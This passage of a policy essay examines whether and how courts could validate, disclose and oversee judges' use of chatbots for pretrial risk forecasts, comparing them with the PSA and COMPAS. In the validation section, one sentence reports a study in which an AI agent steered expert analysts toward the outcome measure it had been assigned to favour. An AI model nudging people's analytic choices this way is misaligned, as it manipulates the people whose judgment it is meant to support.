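A purpose has to be narrow enough to test. "Is he a flight risk?" could refer to leaving the state or forgetting a hearing, so nobody could later say whether the answer was right. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that used patients' predicted costs to stand in for their medical needs. The predictions seemed equally reliable for Black and white patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A court must also keep to the purpose it chose. The New York Advisory Committee on Artificial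 Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a narrow administrative task is gradually used for decisions nobody has tested it for. This can happen easily with a chatbot, because a user only has to type a different question.

A standard prompt can fix the inputs much as a form does, and Mallari and colleagues used one in their reoffending test. A court would also have to switch off web search and any memory of earlier chats, and somebody would still have to fill in the blanks correctly. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, including answering the questions on a risk assessment form from an interview transcript. If the model missed a fact, even a well-validated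 instrument would produce the wrong score.

The only duty a chatbot cannot meet is to publish the weight it gives each factor. Some companies publish a language model's billions of internal numbers, which developers also call "weights", but nobody can read from them how many points a missed court date is worth. A court could estimate this by changing one fact at a time in many descriptions of defendants. But if adding a recent missed date raised the forecast by 12 percentage points on average, and by 2 for some defendants and 30 for others, the court could not tell from the average how much it had counted against any one defendant. The National Center for State Courts, or NCSC (2024), quotes a Michigan ethics opinion warning that an algorithm may give a factor an inappropriate weight, which is hard to rule out when the weight varies from person to person. COMPAS also fails this duty, but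 only because its owner keeps the formula secret.

Validation, bias audits and revalidation all require a version that stays the same. California's three-year revalidation interval suits a points table, but a company may replace a chatbot's model several times in three years. To keep the version fixed, a court could run a downloadable model on its own computers or pay a company to keep one version available. In either case, it could repeat the tests whenever anything changed.

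To record when a judge departs from a chatbot's advice, the court must keep the chatbot's first answer as well as its last, because a judge can rephrase a question until the chatbot agrees. The New York Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence suggests that overriding an AI recommendation could trigger a structured review. If only overrides were reviewed, judges would have a reason to agree with the tool. Also reviewing a random sample of cases in which the judge agreed would remove much of that incentive.

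A chatbot with a frozen model, one permitted question and a fixed form would effectively be a new risk instrument whose weights nobody can read. A court would need evidence that it predicts better than an instrument with public weights.

### What the defence could contest

The invented defendant with a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score of 5 missed one hearing eight months ago and another four years ago. Suppose that instead of using the score, the judge tells a chatbot the defendant's age and charges, and that he has a conviction and "has missed court twice", then asks whether he is likely to miss court again. The chatbot answers yes, puts the chance at 65% and mentions "a pattern of non-compliance".

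His lawyer then finds that he was in jail on the day of the more recent hearing. The PSA doesn't count that absence, so the lawyer can subtract two points, which lowers the defendant's total from five to three and his score from 5 to 4. With the chatbot, the lawyer can only ask the judge to correct the question and try again. If the new answer is 55%, the drop could come from the correction or from chance, and finding out which would take many runs of each version of the question.

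| The lawyer's argument | PSA score of 5 | Chatbot's 65% |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | Correct it and recalculate by hand | Correct it, if the judge discloses the question, and run both versions many times |
| An old absence counts too much | The points are public: one for an old absence, two for one recent absence | Nobody can say how much it counted, and the question gave no dates |
| An irrelevant fact affected the result | Only the listed factors count | Anything the judge typed may have counted |
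| The number is wrong for this county | Compare it with local failure rates, if a study exists | There are no failure rates for this question and model |
| It is less accurate for the defendant's racial group | Cite published audits | There is no audit of this question and model |
| The question was slanted | The form is the same for everyone | "Has missed court twice" may have raised the estimate |

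Unlike the PSA, the chatbot gives a reason, and the lawyer can reply that one absence in four years is not a pattern. But the model may not have used that reason to arrive at 65%, so rebutting it may not undermine the number.

The lawyer's best argument may be that the judge should not have asked the chatbot. An appendix to the report of the New York Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence says judges must not use generative AI to investigate facts independently or to supplement the evidence in the record. NCSC's *AI & the courts* notes that under the model code of judicial conduct, AI output could arguably count as an improper communication outside the parties' presence, and that relying on it could breach the ban on independent investigation. A percentage about a particular defendant, from a source neither side put forward, fits these descriptions better than an answer about the general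 law does.

The lawyer can make these arguments only after learning about the question. Both sides normally see a PSA report. Even so, the lawyer in a five-minute hearing may have time to correct a date but not to argue that the points are badly chosen.

### A minimal local validation

No court appears to have published a validation of a chatbot's forecasts about missed court dates. Existing studies contain most of the elements needed for one, but the design here, including its numbers, is inferred from those studies.

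The county would start with about 2,000 defendants whom judges released and whose cases ended after the model's training, so that the model could not have learned the outcomes. The outcome would be at least one missed court date under the PSA's definition, which allows a direct comparison with the PSA. Using only released defendants follows the method that Zhang and Coston tested. It assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Nobody can confirm the first assumption, so the county should also report how many people it left out because they stayed in jail.

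Staff would fill in the same standard prompt for each defendant from the records available at the first hearing, leaving out name, address and race, and ask the chatbot for a percentage. Web search would have to be off, or the model might look up what happened. The county should choose the outcome and the prompt before asking any AI tool to help with the analysis. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

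Mallari and colleagues ran each experiment three times with randomness set to its minimum. Judges use ordinary products with some randomness, so the county should use the same settings as its judges and run each prompt perhaps ten times. It should score single answers as well as the average of ten, because a judge who asks once does not get the average. Rewording a subset of the prompts would show how much phrasing affects the answers. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial tasks, found that only the strongest models stayed consistent across repeated and reworded questions. But a model that answers legal questions consistently can still vary in its forecasts. The county should also count refusals by group, since a judge who gets one may rephrase the question.

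The county would then report four results:

- **Ranking.** It would calculate the AUC for the chatbot and for the PSA on the same people. With 2,000 defendants, of whom 30% missed court, an AUC of 0.65 would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way.
- **Calibration.** It would compare forecasts with outcomes in bands. If people with forecasts of 60% to 70% missed court only 40% of the time, the county could publish a conversion table, but the raw percentage would be unsafe to use.
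- **Errors by group.** It would set a cutoff that labels as many people high risk as PSA scores of 5 and 6 do, then compare false positive and false negative rates by race and sex. It would also check calibration within each group.
- **Added value.** It would test whether the chatbot's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the PSA score. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* made a similar check against recorded facts and found no improvement.

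Small groups would be the main difficulty. For a group of 200 with the same failure rate, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.65 grows to about 0.09. The true value could be as low as 0.56, which is close to guessing, or as high as 0.74, which is better than any PSA result in the studies above. The county should set the passing standard before it sees the results and say which groups it could not test.

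A successful validation would cover only the model, prompt and county tested. A judge who typed a question in their own words would be using an untested prompt.

### Whether SB 36 would cover the judge's question

California's SB 36 broadly defines a pretrial risk assessment tool as an instrument "used to determine the risks associated with individuals in the pretrial context". The definition depends on how people use the tool, not on how a company markets it, so a chatbot arguably qualifies whenever someone asks it about a defendant's risk. But agencies must publish a tool's line items and scoring, which suggests that the legislature had itemized, scored instruments in mind.

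The broad definition makes little difference to a judge, because the duties to validate and publish fall on agencies. If a probation officer asked a chatbot about the invented defendant and passed the answer to the court as the agency's risk assessment, the agency would have to validate the chatbot locally. It would also break the law by choosing a tool whose weights it couldn't publish. Neither duty would apply if the judge asked the chatbot the same question.

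The reporting rules go slightly further. California's yearly report must name the tool that informs court release decisions in each county programme, and courts as well as agencies must supply data. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot belongs in that report if judges regularly ask it about risk, but a judge's private question is probably not part of a county programme. The statute also declares an intent to evaluate "any risk assessment tool employed in a pretrial setting", which supports a broad reading but places no duty on the judge. The legislature could close the gap by barring judges from considering a tool's risk forecast unless the duties placed on agencies have been met for that tool.

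### A ban on asking about outcomes or risk

Some courts have banned more than forecasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Kerala High Court in India barred the state's district courts from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning, but allowed the tools for administrative work and translation if someone verifies the output.

Critics' objections that bans waste a useful tool and do not work are good arguments against Judge Neals's ban on AI in research and drafting, but they are much weaker against a ban on risk questions. The benefits that Judge Allison Goddard and other judges describe come from research, drafting and organising documents. Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Government that the best approach is "to run towards technology, not away from it".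 She also warned that law students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume that it is allowed.

Another objection is that validated tools are flawed too. The PSA ranks people only moderately well, and its violence flag may have no predictive value for Black defendants in Bernalillo County. But a judge there can discount the flag because researchers tested it and published the result. An untested chatbot may have the same flaw or a worse one, and the judge has no way of knowing. The objection is a reason to drop instruments that fail their tests, but it doesn't justify adding an untested one.

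The ban is harder to justify in a court with no risk instrument. The judge has to make a forecast anyway, and a chatbot might make a better one, since models from 2024 were nearly as accurate as COMPAS. However, those models overpredicted reoffending, which could lead judges to jail more people at bail hearings. The court could instead adopt an instrument with public scoring rules. If a newer model passed a local validation, the case for the ban would be much weaker, so the rule should allow for that possibility.

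A ban also has to cover answers the judge did not ask for, such as a remark in a file summary that the defendant seems likely to flee. Giammalva Bonfigli discusses a 2023 data protection ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice considered how much an automated result influenced the decision in practice, rather than who formally made it. By that test, a judge who signs whatever the chatbot suggests has not really made the decision.

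### Approved tools only

Approval can protect confidential data and keep staff away from unknown products, but it may establish little else, as New York's experience shows. The New York Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence reports that the state's first approved list included ChatGPT, which it describes as running on an open training model, although press coverage described the permitted tools as private models. The policy states that approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. It also states that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and writing.

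The committee's account of specialised research tools also shows why security and accuracy need separate tests. Nearly 100 judges, lawyers and librarians in the court system tried four products, and most respondents favoured buying the AI versions of Lexis and Westlaw. Technical staff then found that the Lexis product met security standards and the Westlaw product did not. Neither step measured how often the answers were wrong, so the committee relied on a 2024 Stanford study for that. In the study, the Lexis product gave false or falsely sourced answers 17% of the time and the Westlaw product 33%. Both products have probably changed since, so the courts would need new figures.

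Williams points out that the committee's members serve part-time, an arrangement better suited to writing guidance than to producing evidence. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Daniel Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. If courts used it to measure errors on each task, it could supply the missing evidence, and approval could then apply to individual tasks instead of a whole product.

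### Disclosure of every use

Disclosure lets the parties check a chatbot's answer while they can still affect the decision. Requiring it for every use would produce many notices about spelling checks and searches, and the parties could miss the few that matter.

It might also encourage judges to hide their use of chatbots. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites evidence that people have less trust in those who disclose using AI. In its own experiment, AI systems reviewed 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with only the AI-use statement changed. The systems did not mark papers down for ordinary AI assistance, but there was some evidence that they did when the statement credited an AI agent or an AI author. Neither finding concerns courts, but a judge who discloses a chatbot's help may reasonably expect an appeal that a colleague who did not disclose it would avoid.

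The record should be automatic, so that it does not depend on the judge's candour. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that no record stops a determined cheat, but argues that keeping one discourages rule-breaking. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the state's judges currently have no duty to disclose AI use, but calls tracking it in chambers best practice. A court could log every use this way and notify the parties only when the chatbot's answer might affect the result.

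*Is disclosure and certification of the use of generative AI really necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) warns that orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use can have disadvantages. The New York committee sees no reason for lawyers to disclose AI help if they have checked the filing. These arguments against disclosure do not apply well to judges. The other side has every reason to look for mistakes in a lawyer's filing, and the judge can punish the lawyer for them, whereas a judge's order takes effect at once and may never be appealed.

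### Treating the chatbot like a law clerk or a search engine

Judges don't normally tell the parties what they typed into a search engine or what their clerks drafted, so some people see no reason for them to disclose their use of a chatbot. The comparison with a clerk is useful as a reminder to check a chatbot's output. In the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, Judge Schlegel tells colleagues to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything.

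The comparison with clerks is a weaker argument for silence, because a court appoints its clerks, binds them to confidentiality, and can question or discipline them. Giammalva Bonfigli argues that private use of a chatbot lacks even these basic conditions for checking the judge's supervision, and that courts should create equivalents instead of banning the technology. Schlegel adds in *The tool followed my instructions* that his tool stayed within the question he had set, while an experienced clerk can see the underlying question. If a judge asks only how many court dates a defendant missed, "two" is a correct answer, but a good clerk would also mention the letter showing that he was in hospital for one of them.

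Not all human help is confidential, either. Under the New York rules that the committee reproduces, a judge who wants advice from a disinterested legal expert must tell the parties who the expert is, give them a copy of any written advice and let them respond. A chatbot from a private company arguably resembles that outside expert as much as it resembles a clerk.

Whether a chatbot is comparable to a search engine depends on how the judge uses its answer. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026) contrasts search engines, which retrieve information, with AI products, which generate new text. Its claim that an AI product can use only its training data is out of date, because many now search the web. A chatbot serves as a search engine if it points the judge to a case and the judge reads it, because the case itself then supports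 the ruling. A chatbot's risk forecast has no such source for the judge to read. If a human clerk had worked out a 65% risk by a private method and the judge had relied on it, the defence would have a strong claim to see the calculation.

### Oversight for each kind of request

| Request | Suggested oversight | From sources | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Read every authority in a reliable database; keep a log; no routine notice | New York committee: do not rely on AI to confirm citations. Pennsylvania board: track use | No notice if the judge relies only on what they have read |
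| Word meaning | Publish the questions and answers; compare them with other evidence of usage | Judge Newsom's practice of publishing and repeating questions | Let the parties respond before the ruling |
| Factual estimate | Ask the parties for evidence instead | New York committee: no AI fact-finding outside the record | If the judge has already asked, disclose it and disregard the answer |
| Draft | Decide first; read the file; check for omissions; keep the drafts | New York committee: judges may use AI to help draft but not to decide | Notify the parties if the draft supplied reasons the judge had not already formed |
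| Outcome or risk | No use before local validation; then notice, saved answers and a record of departures | Brazil and Kerala restrict such uses | Applying the risk-instrument duties to a judge's chatbot |

Repeating the question is not enough when a court asks a chatbot what a word means. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked chatbots whether conduct was legally reasonable. The answers varied less than people's and tended to favour the government and corporations more. In a criminal case, thirty similar answers could therefore all favour the prosecution. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) favours a method that starts with the parties and their lawyers. Under such a method, each side could submit its own questions and object to the other's before the ruling. The parties in *Ross*, the hot-car case, could not do this.

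Courts should check chatbot drafts and summaries most carefully for omissions. Omission was the most common problem in *TriBench-Ko*, where the models averaged 0.45 out of 1 on it (higher is better). The strongest models scored above 0.87 on hallucination, or invented content. Yet most court rules concentrate on false citations, which the best models now handle comparatively well. At a bail hearing, the defence lawyer, if there is one, may be the only person who knows the file well enough to spot an omission.
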